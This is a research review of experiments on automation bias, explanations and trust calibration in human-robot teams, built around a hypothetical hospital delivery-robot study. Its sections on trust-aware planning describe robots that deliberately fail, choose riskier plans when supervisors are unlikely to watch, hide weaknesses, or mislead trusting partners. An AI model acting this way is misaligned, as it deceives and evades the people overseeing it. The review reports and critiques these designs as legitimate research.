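The clearest reduction in over-reliance comes from an experiment in which participants could spot a bad recommendation from one phrase. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) analysed data from 105 crowd workers who played a chef preparing several meals with different delivery times. For most of them, a planner recommended each next step. In some groups, about 15% of the recommendations were wrong because the planner replaced the best step with one for a meal that was due later. These were still ordinary cooking steps, so they did not look absurd.

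| Type of message | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | "Chop the tomato." |
| Causal links | "Chop the tomato for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal." |
| Subgoal | "Chop the tomato for the salad meal." |

The subgoal message named the meal the step was for, so participants could compare it with the delivery times on the screen and notice if the planner was working on the wrong meal. The causal-link message accurately listed everything the step could contribute to, but it did not show which meal the planner was working on.

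Participants who saw subgoal messages avoided more bad recommendations than those who saw either of the other messages, and the difference was significant in one of the two games. All three groups followed a similarly high share of the good recommendations, so the subgoal group was not just more reluctant to follow the planner. However, each group had only 15 people, and the researchers had warned them to look out for bad recommendations. The result shows that people can use such an explanation when they are already looking for faults, but not that it would prompt an unsuspecting nurse to look.

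The messages also had a lasting benefit. In a final game without recommendations, people who had seen subgoal messages had shorter meal delivery delays than people who had seen only faulty recommendations, even if the subgoals had come with faulty recommendations too. They had apparently learned something about organising the task, which would help them whenever the planner was unavailable.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), used a robot whose explanations changed when it was likely to be wrong. Participants searched buildings in a virtual town. Before each one, the robot declared it safe or dangerous, and participants decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time but saved their lives if there was danger inside. The analysis covers 140 crowd workers, who each did three missions of eight buildings with one version of the robot.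 One robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that could miss gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe.

Each robot gave either no explanation, its confidence as a percentage, or a list of what its sensors had found. The sensor list could reveal the camera's fault, for example when the camera had detected no gunmen but the microphone had picked up an unfriendly conversation. The same conflict lowered the robot's stated confidence. When participants entered the building, they found out whether the robot had been right, so they could learn these patterns.

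With the faulty robot, people made the right decision 71.9% of the time without an explanation, 87.0% with the sensor list and 91.9% with the confidence figure. Both improvements were significant. The proportion of recommendations that people followed did not change significantly, but it combines right and wrong recommendations. Some arithmetic separates them:

wrong recommendations followed = (wrong recommendations + recommendations followed − right decisions) ÷ 2

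Every quantity in the formula is a percentage of all decisions. The formula works because following a wrong recommendation raises the number followed and lowers the number of right decisions. For the ten invented nurses described earlier, it gives (40 + 73 − 81) ÷ 2, or 16%, which matches their 32 wrong acceptances in 200 decisions. Wang and colleagues report that the robot was wrong in 16.7% of cases, so the table below estimates the two kinds of mistake for people with the faulty robot.

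| Explanation | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Wrong recommendations followed (estimate) | Right recommendations rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 71.9% | 57% | 22% |
| Sensor findings | 81.5% | 87.0% | 34% | 9% |
| Confidence | 84.6% | 91.9% | 28% | 4% |

The estimates suggest that each explanation reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They are rough, partly because participants who died had to search the town again, which changed how many errors they encountered.

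However, people without an explanation had little way of telling when the robot was wrong, so their mistakes are not good evidence of automation bias. The explanations helped by supplying the missing information. The experiment did not test whether an explanation would give a nurse a reason to look at the notice board when the closure is already posted there.

Explanations also raised trust in the faulty robot's ability from 4.31 to more than 6 out of 7. This was close to the ratings for the robot that was always right, so a trust questionnaire would barely have shown which robot was faulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful, which is plausible. People who saw only the confidence figure felt they understood the robot's decisions, although the figure did not show that the camera was broken. If the microphone had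 failed too, they would have had less chance of noticing than people who saw the sensor list.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), thirty people accepted or rejected plans for a robot that had to move balls between rooms. A language model wrote some of the plans, half of which were wrong. In one condition, participants first read an explanation that stated whether the plan worked and, if not, what was wrong with it, such as a missing step. These explanations, which the researchers wrote, left participants with little to check themselves.

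Participants judged an average of 1.76 out of two plans correctly with the explanation, compared with 1.52 without it. The improvement was significant, but the explanation effectively gave participants the answer before they decided. It is more surprising that participants with the explanation still got about 12% of their decisions wrong. The experiment shows that people mostly use a correct verdict when they have one, which is of limited help to a designer whose software does not detect that its plan is wrong.

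Explanations hardly changed people's trust in the language model. Chen and colleagues think this may be because people cared mainly about whether the plans were right, or because the explanations revealed the planner's faults as well as its successes. Trust ratings would not have shown the improvement in people's decisions.

Participants in another condition could ask the model to revise part of its plan. Their trust tended to rise and their accuracy tended to fall, though neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assumed a revised plan had been corrected and checked it less carefully. A nurse who asks the robot for a second route could make the same assumption, even though the robot would plan that route from the same outdated map.

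### Explanations as a sign of competence

One proposed reason for increased over-reliance is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, so they may accept the robot's reasons without examining them. If so, nurses in the corridor study who see the placebo message should accept more routes than nurses who see no message, whether or not corridor A is open. The wrong explanation should have a stronger effect, because it describes a check that a competent robot would make. In both groups, c should fall while d′ stays the same.

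The evacuation messages fit this account only partly, since adding an empty reason to the invitation made little difference. In the restaurant game, causal-link messages looked like explanations, but people who saw them did not follow noticeably more bad recommendations than people who saw no explanation. Chen and colleagues found no increase in trust either. In the vehicle experiment, people became more willing to accept correct recommendations but not wrong ones, although an effect that depended only on the presence of reasons should have increased both.

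The account fits claims that sound specific better. "I know the closest exit" attracted many more people than "I am a robot", although participants could verify neither the robot's knowledge nor the distance to the exit. People may therefore respond to what an explanation implies about the robot's abilities rather than to the fact that it gives one. If so, a corridor study could find that the placebo explanation has no effect and the wrong explanation has a large one. The placebo result alone would then not show that nurses are hard to mislead.

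### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits of doing so. They predict that an explanation will reduce over-reliance when using it to check the answer takes less effort than solving the task without it. They tested this with mazes in which a simulated AI helped people find the exit. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake.

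This account predicts that the checkable message will help little in the corridor study as described, because the task is already easy. A nurse who reads one notice and looks at the floor plan can choose the right corridor without knowing anything about the robot's map. If the board instead had 30 notices covering the whole hospital, it might take a minute to read. A message naming the corridor and the lift that the route depends on would let the nurse look for only two notices, perhaps in ten seconds. The advantage of the checkable message over the cost message should therefore grow with the length of the board. The account also predicts that nurses will check more when the robot carries urgent medicine, whichever message they see.

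Several results are consistent with people weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. Comparing one meal with its delivery time is easier than working out the best next step in a busy kitchen, but the message that listed three possible meals didn't allow this easier comparison. In the drone study, about four in five crowd workers looked at the video or wanted to when there was one event to check, but only about one in five viewed both videos when two drones reported events at once. Pilots in the NASA experiment looked up more information when the landing was risky and checking was therefore more useful.

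The vehicle experiment may fit as well. To find an overlooked condition, students had to compare the symbols on the map with the computer's graphs, which could take nearly as much effort as choosing a vehicle themselves. But this interpretation is post hoc, and one could too readily call checking easy whenever an explanation helped and hard whenever it did not. These robot and vehicle experiments did not measure the effort of checking separately. A corridor study could do so before the main trials by timing one group of nurses as they solve the task alone and another as they use the message to verify a route.

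Effort can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Chen and colleagues' study made mistakes even after reading whether the plan was right. Some people may not read or believe such a message. The effort explanation also assumes that people suspect there is something to check, but a nurse who has never seen the robot fail might not spend even ten seconds on the notice board.

### Too much detail

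More detail can also make an explanation worse by taking up time and attention. If this happens in the corridor study, nurses with the checkable message should miss more notices and answer fewer ward messages than nurses with the shorter cost message. The problem should get worse as ward messages arrive more often and disappear when nurses have unlimited time. Overload does not necessarily increase acceptance, since a confused nurse could just as easily reject the route. Overload leads to over-reliance only if accepting is the easier response or the robot continues unless someone stops it.

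Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found signs that detailed explanations overloaded people when two drones reported events at the same time. With short explanations, 64% of crowd workers understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% with detailed ones. But only about 16 people watched each recording, so the gap amounts to two or three people, and the recordings also differed in other ways. Participants did not report a higher workload with detailed explanations (median 84.5) than with short ones (median 86).

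Nayyar and colleagues tested length more directly in a second experiment with 116 participants. A long message about the emergency and the robot's knowledge of the building persuaded no more people to follow the robot than the sentence about the closest exit did (39% against 42%). The longer message also delayed evacuation by about seven and a half seconds, which could matter in a fire.

More detail does not always overload people. Students in the vehicle experiment made correct decisions faster and reported less workload with the fuller display. This may be because the students considered one recommendation at a time and could use the extra detail to decide, while people watching several drones had to choose where to look before the situation changed. Vered and colleagues found that explanations saved time without changing how demanding people thought the task was. In Zou and Borst's study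 of path planning algorithms, more detail improved some answers and made others worse.

Of these accounts, the effort of checking explains the most results, including the cases where explanations helped. It can also combine with the others. For example, a long explanation takes more effort to check, and a nurse who is too busy to check it may rely instead on how competent it makes the robot seem. The table lists what each study measured and what its result implies about over-reliance.

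| Study | Explanation | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayyar and colleagues | Empty or unverifiable reasons to follow a guide robot | Share who followed the robot | More following with specific claims; no clear effect of an empty reason; following was not an error |
| Agrawal and Cleland-Huang | Reports of what drones detected and did | Questions about what happened | Many missed errors, but no comparison without explanations |
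| Rosenthal and Carter | Which squares the robot should avoid | Performance in a second task, error reports, trust ratings | More attention to the second task at first; no sign of more missed errors |
| Sadler and colleagues | Chance of a safe landing, with or without reasons | Trust, checking, agreement | More trust and agreement, less checking; over-reliance not tested |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | The computer's calculations | Right and wrong advice accepted | More right advice accepted; over-reliance unchanged |
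| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | The computer's confidence | Right and wrong advice accepted | No overall effect; less acceptance of all advice when confidence was lower |
| Vered and colleagues | Several forms, in a game and a radiology task | Errors from excessive reliance, accuracy, time | Over-reliance unchanged or higher; accuracy often better |
| Das and colleagues | The meal that a recommended step was for | Bad recommendations avoided | Less over-reliance, significant in one of two games |
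| Wang and colleagues | Sensor findings or confidence | Right decisions, recommendations followed | More right decisions with a faulty robot; probably less over-reliance |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the plan was right, and why | Plans judged correctly, trust | Better judgements, but the explanation gave the answer; trust unchanged |

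## Planners and interfaces designed to correct trust

An explanation gives people information and leaves them to adjust their own trust, whereas some planners choose the robot's actions partly to influence that trust. Some interfaces keep the plan unchanged but change what people must do before accepting it. Researchers have tested both the planners and the interfaces with people, but only the interface experiments counted how often people accepted wrong advice.

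### Trust as a hidden state

A robot can't observe trust directly, but it can infer trust from whether people intervene. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) used this idea in a planner for clearing a table. A robot arm reaches for one of three plastic bottles, a can of fish or a wine glass, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object instead. The team earns 1 point when the robot moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses no points if the robot drops a bottle, 4 if it drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass. If the person picks up the object, the score doesn't change.

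The planner is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues used data from 222 online participants to estimate how trust changes after each success, failure or intervention, and how trust affects the decision to intervene.

A simpler version with only two levels of trust shows how the method works. Suppose that people with high trust let the robot take the glass 90% of the time, and people with low trust 30% of the time. At the start, the robot gives each level a probability of 50%. It reaches for the glass and the person does not intervene, which makes high trust more likely:

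P(high trust) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

The robot then moves the glass safely. If a success turns low trust into high trust 40% of the time, the probability of high trust rises to 75% + 0.4 × 25%, or 85%.

The planner predicts these changes to choose an action. Suppose one bottle and the glass remain, everyone lets the robot take the bottle, and a failure turns high trust into low trust half the time. The table compares three ways to begin.

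| First action | Chance that the person lets the robot take the glass | Expected points if the robot never breaks the glass | Expected points if it breaks the glass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the glass | 60% | 2.80 | −3.68 |
| Move the bottle | 72% | 3.16 | −4.62 |
| Drop the bottle on purpose | 45% | 1.35 | −3.51 |

A reliable robot should move the bottle first, because succeeding makes people more willing to let it take the glass. An unreliable robot does best by dropping the bottle, because the person is then more likely to step in and save the glass.

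Chen and colleagues tested the reliable case with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory. Their trust-aware planner started with the bottles, while a comparison planner that ignored trust started with the glass. Online, participants using the trust-aware planner intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass, and teams scored significantly more points. The laboratory results were similar. Because the robot always succeeded, every intervention was unnecessary. The experiments therefore showed that the planner reduced under-reliance, but they could not show any effect on over-reliance.

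The researchers studied the unreliable case only in simulation, where they also cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points. When the simulated person let the robot take the can, the planner inferred that trust was high and had the robot deliberately fail to move the bottles before reaching for the glass.

This strategy makes sense only because the robot has to try every object and the arm cannot speak. In the two-object example, a robot that moved the bottle and left the glass to the person would earn 1 point, far more than any value in the last column. A hospital robot with a screen could warn the nurse. A nurse who discovered that the robot had staged a failure would have good reason to doubt its other behaviour.

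### The expected plan or the cheaper one

A planner can also use its estimate of trust to decide when to surprise people. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, consider a supervisor who has a different map from the robot's. The robot can follow the plan that the supervisor expects, or a cheaper one that looks wrong on the supervisor's map. A supervisor who is watching may stop the surprising plan, but people watch less as their trust grows. The planner therefore calculates:

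expected cost = P(not watching) × cost if unwatched + P(watching) × cost if watched

Suppose corridor A reopened this morning, and the robot's map shows this but the nurse has not heard. The nurse expects the robot to take corridor B, which costs 75 whether or not anyone watches. Corridor A costs 60 if the robot completes the route, and 110 if the nurse is watching, stops it and sends it back. Zahedi and colleagues estimated from their experiment that people watch 72% of the time at the lowest of four trust levels and 23% at the highest. The expected cost of A is therefore 0.28 × 60 + 0.72 × 110 = 96 at the lowest level and 0.77 × 60 + 0.23 × 110 = 71.5 at the highest. The robot should take B while trust is low and switch to A once trust is high.

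The full planner also accounts for later rounds. It assumes that an expected plan raises trust by one level. A surprising plan can lower trust if somebody is watching, but otherwise also raises it by one level if the robot reaches its goal.

Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants either watched the robot or earned extra points by labelling images. The trust-aware robot followed the expected plan at the two lower trust levels and its lower-cost plan at the two higher ones. Its average total cost, which included the time participants spent watching, was 156, compared with 3,170 for a robot that always did what people expected. Nearly all of this gap must come from one of the four tasks, where the expected plan had a cost of 500 and the lower-cost plan had a cost of 19. In the other tasks, the costs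 of the two plans differed by at most 9.

Trust in the last round averaged 0.74 out of 1 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with a robot that chose between the two plans at random, and 0.39 with one that always took the more efficient plan. But both plans always reached the goal, so participants who stopped watching were right to do so.

If corridor A is closed but the robot's map shows it as open, the same calculation sends the robot through A when the nurse is least likely to be watching. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the robot's model is correct. To avoid problems such as automation bias, they suggest that the planner could include a small probability that the robot fails while unobserved, with a large penalty for that failure. In the example, a 10% chance of an unrecorded closure and an extra cost of 200 for an unwatched failure would add 0.77 × 0.1 × 200, or 15.4,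 to the expected cost of A at the highest trust level. This would bring the total to about 87, so the robot would keep to B.

### Trust as a requirement

A designer can make trust part of the task instead of treating it as a means to lower costs. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) do this with temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually". In one of their examples, a self-driving car has to visit three junctions in order without the driver's trust ever falling below 2 out of 7. It must also arrive with at least a 50% probability that trust is 6 or higher. The planner looks for the route most likely to meet all these conditions.

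Twenty-one people tried the planner in a driving simulator. Drives met the requirements 85% of the time on the planner's routes and 77.5% of the time on the shortest routes. Average trust was 4.60 for the planner's routes and 4.39 for the shortest ones. Yu and colleagues report no significance test for either difference. The 85% also doesn't match their counts, in which 18 of 21 participants met one set of requirements and 17 of 21 met the other, or 83% overall. These results are weak evidence that the method raises trust, and they don't show whether it makes trust more accurate.

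The requirements set a minimum for trust but no maximum. The same language could express a maximum, for example by requiring trust to stay below 5 until the car has passed a kind of incident it handles badly.

*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey et al., 2017) presents a method that assigns more destinations to robots the operator trusts more. Once trust is high enough, a robot can suggest that the operator guide it along a shorter but riskier path between obstacles. The researchers demonstrated the method in simulations with human input. If the operator trusted a robot more than its abilities justified, the method could give that robot more work and more dangerous paths.

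### Learning what the user values

People may reject a plan because the robot balances its goals wrongly, for example by ignoring quiet hours. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), 24 students searched 40 sites per mission for threats. At each site, a system recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first, which protected a simulated soldier but took about 15 seconds. One version of the system learned from participants' choices how much they valued the soldier's health relative to saving time, and adopted the same balance. Two other versions kept fixed values.

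Average trust was 0.65 out of 1 with the adaptive version and 0.42 and 0.45 with the other two. Participants followed about 36 of its 40 recommendations, compared with 28 or 29 for the others, and reported less workload. Team performance did not differ significantly. Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so the adaptive system mainly learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. Because the results combine good and bad recommendations, the higher agreement does not show that participants relied on the system more appropriately. A nurse with a needless habit of preferring corridor B, for example, would also agree more often with a robot that had learned that habit.

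Over-reliance also makes values harder to learn. In Bhat and colleagues' model, a person with trust *t* accepts a recommendation with probability:

P(accept) = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the person would choose the recommended action if they did not defer to the system. If *t* is 0.2, a nurse accepts a route she likes (*p* = 0.8) 84% of the time and one she dislikes (*p* = 0.2) 36% of the time. If *t* is 0.9, the figures are 98% and 92%, so the robot can learn almost nothing about what she wants from her acceptance.

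### Rewarding trust can hide a robot's faults

A planner rewarded for trust may lead people to trust a robot more than they should. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, a planner set to maximise trust had the robot reach first for the glass, which it usually broke. Trust was lowest at the start, so the person was most likely to step in then and not see the robot fail. This planner kept trust higher by hiding the robot's main weakness, but it averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the planner that maximised the team's points.

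Chen and colleagues therefore reward the robot for the team's result rather than for trust, which is better but does not rule out manipulation. In the simulations in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot recommends, and a robot rewarded only for the mission learns to exploit this. Adding a reward for trust stopped the manipulation in longer interactions, but not when the robot was about to meet the person for the last time. A robot can also mislead people who trust it. In an example from *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a robot misleads a trusting partner into carrying extra plates, but carries all the plates itself when its partner is fully rational.

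Another option is to reward calibrated trust. *CRiDiT* (2026), which concerns AI systems built on language models, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. If the gap in either direction exceeds a threshold, the system warns the user. A robot planner could penalize the size of this gap. But if the software estimated its trustworthiness from an outdated map, the estimate would be too high, and the software might try to raise the nurse's trust. Closing the gap also wouldn't ensure that the nurse rejects the routes that are wrong.

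Chen, Zahedi, Yu, Bhat and their colleagues did not report how often participants accepted wrong plans in any of their experiments with people. A direct test would have one group of nurses work with a trust-aware planner and another with an ordinary one, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong routes. If the trust-aware group accepted more of both the right and the wrong routes, the planner would have made nurses less critical.

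### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing changes how people make a decision. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked online participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a confidence figure. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covers 199 people.

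Participants followed 64% of the wrong suggestions when the suggestions appeared immediately and 48% with cognitive forcing. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to replace. The last row is an estimate from the other two rows, given that a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
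| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing removed less than half of the harm done by wrong suggestions, and people without the AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The estimate also suggests that cognitive forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, which would explain why overall accuracy hardly changed. With an AI that was wrong less often, it could reduce overall accuracy. The delay matters too, since a 30-second wait on each trial would add ten minutes to the 20-trial corridor task.

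A better-targeted question may reduce over-reliance with less mental effort. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both, and some about neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Participants nevertheless thought the less effective "what if" questions were more helpful.

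Neither experiment used robot motion. The equivalent for a delivery robot would be to ask the nurse "What must be true of corridor A for this route to work?" before showing the accept button. This should help when the map is outdated, because the nurse would check the notice board to answer. After a few weeks, however, nurses might give the same answer every time without looking, and a single-session study would miss this.

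### Practice with planted failures

People could also learn a robot's limits before they depend on it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes, as an untested design idea, structured first sessions in which users experience the conditions under which a robot fails. Such sessions may not improve monitoring, since teaching people about omission and commission errors in Skitka's experiment reduced only commission errors.

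In the corridor study, nurses could practise on six routes, two of them wrong, and see the right answer after each. A comparison group would practise on six correct routes, so that both groups spent the same time practising. The instructions should state that the wrong routes were planted, because nurses might otherwise conclude that the robot is wrong a third of the time. Early failures can cause a lasting drop in trust, so the main trials have to test whether practising with wrong routes makes nurses reject more correct routes as well as more wrong ones.

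### Showing doubt and asking for help

A robot can show its uncertainty with every plan or ask for help only when that uncertainty is high. Displayed confidence had mixed effects in the experiments described earlier, but those tested a robot's danger reports and a choice between vehicles, not the details of a path. People can read a number quickly, but a low one can make them reject good plans as well as bad ones. The number also has to measure the relevant uncertainty. A planner could report 99% confidence that corridor A is the shortest route on its map without estimating whether the map is current. A nurse would find "The robot last checked corridor A nine days ago" more useful than that percentage.

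Asking for help adds time to each plan, so the decision to ask should depend on how serious a failed plan would be. If a question takes ten seconds of a nurse's time and a blocked route wastes five minutes, the robot should ask whenever it estimates the chance of a blockage at more than 10 ÷ 300, or about 3%. The threshold should be lower if the robot is carrying urgent medicine.

A robot with an outdated map may not detect its own errors, and so may not ask for help with them. Its requests about other plans could even make these errors harder to catch. If the robot asks for help with six of the eight wrong routes in the corridor task, the nurse may assume that the other two are safe because it did not ask about them. Welzel and colleagues tested permission requests that had no right answer, so the effect of help requests on over-reliance still needs to be tested. That test should score the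 plans the robot asks about separately from those it does not.

### Personalised explanations

People differ in which explanations they like and which they use well. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) tested personalised explanations on a task similar to route planning. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

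The software recorded which type of explanation each person liked and which type led to mistakes. It then mixed the two records:

chance of showing a type = λ × (preference share) + (1 − λ) × (performance share)

The weight λ is high when the software predicts that the person will choose the right turn anyway. Suppose a nurse's preference share for decision trees is 10%, but their performance share is 60% because she makes few mistakes with them. She sees a decision tree 20% of the time when λ is 0.8, and 50% of the time at a difficult junction where λ is 0.2.

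Sixty participants each compared this balanced method with one alternative. They accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with the balanced method than with random explanations or with explanations chosen only by preference. They also took significantly fewer unnecessary steps than with the preference-only method, so the gain did not come from rejecting suggestions indiscriminately. But the balanced method did no better than giving everyone explanations as sentences, the format that worked best overall in an earlier study of 30 people. Personalisation may therefore be most useful when a designer does not know which format works best. It also takes users some extra time, since the software needs practice drives to learn about each person.

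The explanations were also unusually easy to check. The researchers wrote them by hand and trained participants to recognise clues planted in the wrong ones, such as a mention of the weather. A real planner's mistakes do not come with such clues. The software also had the correct turn for every junction, which it used to identify the explanations that led to errors. A hospital robot that had the correct route would not propose a wrong one, so it could detect a nurse's mistakes only afterwards, from failed deliveries.

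## Judging whether a study shows automation bias

To show automation bias, a study needs evidence that participants accepted wrong plans because the robot proposed them, when they could have detected the errors. Readers can use the seven questions below to check a published study for this evidence, and researchers can use them before collecting data, while faults are still easy to fix.

| Question | Sign of a fault | What the study can still show |
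|---|---|---|
| Could participants have known that the plan was wrong? | The robot is the only source of information | How persuasive the robot is |
| Did people do better without the robot when its plan was wrong? | Every group received the robot's plans | How versions of the robot compare |
| Did the researchers score right and wrong plans separately? | The results give only accuracy or agreement | Overall performance |
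| Was there a placebo explanation? | The only comparison is with no message | The effect of showing that message, for whatever reason |
| Did behaviour change? | Every result is a rating | What people think of the robot |
| Were the stakes and time pressure realistic? | Flat pay, no other work, or too little time to check | That an effect can occur, but not how often it would at work |
| Did the researchers fix the analysis in advance? | No dated plan, and one significant result among many measures | An idea to test in the next study |

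*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people do not consult readily accessible evidence that the system's output is wrong, as when a nurse approves corridor A without reading the notice board that lists it as closed. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway, as when the nurse reads that A is closed and still approves it. Both forms require accessible evidence, which the video about the 4 PM medication lacked.

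Even when participants can access the evidence, they may accept a wrong plan for reasons other than automation bias. They may have found the evidence hard to use, which a no-robot group would reveal, or they may have favoured the wrong option from the start. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments, three of which found no automation bias. One of the three tested 124 police officers, and another tested 114 people on mental health diagnoses. The researchers in all three concluded that people mainly accepted advice that matched what they already believed. A nurse who always uses corridor A may approve the robot's route through it for the same reason. Asking for her choice before showing her the route would reveal this.

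The 35 experiments most often measured automation bias as agreement with wrong recommendations. A study should also report how often people rejected correct ones.

Placebo explanations are less common, but Romeo and Conti describe one experiment that used them. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) had 220 clinicians choose antidepressants using a computer's recommendation that came with no explanation, a placebo explanation or one of two real explanations. Simple explanations with little information were particularly misleading when the recommendation was wrong.

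Relying only on ratings can even lead a researcher to recommend the worse design. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred and trusted the versions that showed suggestions immediately, although they followed more wrong suggestions with them.

Unrealistic stakes distort results in ways that are hard to predict. In an experiment by Sato and colleagues (2020), participants in a high-risk condition trusted a 70% reliable alerting system more, particularly when they were busy, although higher risk might be expected to make people more careful. The effect of time pressure is easier to predict. Cao and colleagues (2023) limited both how long 40 people could study a problem before seeing an AI's suggestion and how long they had to decide afterwards. People stayed closer to the suggestion when they had less time to decide, while more time to study the problem first helped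 them trust their own judgement. Readers can't see this difference if a study reports only the total time per trial.

The last question matters because researchers can usually analyse their data in many ways. Someone who tests ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one significant result even if explanations do nothing. Preregistration, publishing a dated plan before collecting data, prevents researchers from choosing their main measure after seeing the results. The plan should also include the sample size and the rules for excluding participants. Unplanned analyses are still useful if researchers label them as unplanned, as Goyal and colleagues did in the hallway study.

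### Who takes part

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and attributes much of the difference to motivation. Among the studies that found bias, it describes five with crowd workers, two with experts doing unfamiliar tasks, and three with experts doing their own kind of task, where the evidence for bias was much weaker. These counts are approximate, because the groups add up to ten, not nine, and the list of nine contains one study twice.

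The survey infers low motivation by comparing studies that also differ in other ways. Crowd workers usually know less about the subject than experts do. Most of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which are harder to check than statements about the present. Any of these differences could explain the pattern.

Two experiments in Romeo and Conti's review suggest that experts are susceptible to automation bias even when doing familiar work. They should be largely immune if low motivation were the main cause.

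| Participants | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists reading mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists reading mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Cardiology fellows reading heart traces | 84.9% | 41.7% |
| Other physicians reading heart traces | 86.4% | 27.4% |

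It is unclear from the review whether the higher figures come from doctors working alone or with correct advice. If they had correct advice, part of each fall is due to losing useful help rather than to harm from bad advice. The doctors also knew that no patient depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than in a clinic. Even so, a lack of interest seems unlikely to explain such large falls among people doing a version of their own job.

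The table also shows that experience protected people within a single profession, where motivation was probably similar. Dikmen and Burns (2022) tested the effect of knowledge more directly by giving some of their 40 students information about lending to use alongside an AI's loan assessments. The information helped those students rely less on wrong predictions.

Attempts to raise motivation have had mixed results. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had 93 people select job candidates with an AI's help. Warning them that the AI could make errors significantly changed how thoroughly they checked its recommendations, but emphasising their responsibility did not. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, over-reliance depended on how much money was at stake. Motivation therefore probably contributes to automation bias, but the evidence does not show that it explains most of the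 bias. Knowledge of the subject looks at least as important.

A corridor study could separate the two explanations by recruiting both nurses and crowd workers, and paying half of each group a bonus for every right decision. If the bonus brought crowd workers' over-reliance down to the nurses' level, that would strongly support the survey's explanation. If the bonus made little difference but a short lesson on reading the notices reduced over-reliance, lack of knowledge would be the better explanation. Both groups would need no-robot controls, since careless people also make mistakes when they work alone.

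A crowd worker who accepts a route to finish sooner still shows automation bias, even if the cause is low motivation, because they have let the robot's output replace their own checking. It is unclear whether such a result generalises to nurses, who may be more motivated than crowd workers but may also lack motivation at the end of a night shift.

Studies should report qualifications, training or years of experience rather than rely on people's ratings of their own expertise. They should measure knowledge of AI separately. In an experiment with 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that those with a little knowledge of AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge balanced the two best. A sample of engineering students could therefore give misleading results about nurses even if both groups were equally good at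 reading floor plans.

### Explanations and verification in the 35 experiments

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. In one experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to promote over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tested four types of explanation with 41 participants who screened chemotherapy prescriptions, and none significantly improved their ability to detect wrong recommendations.

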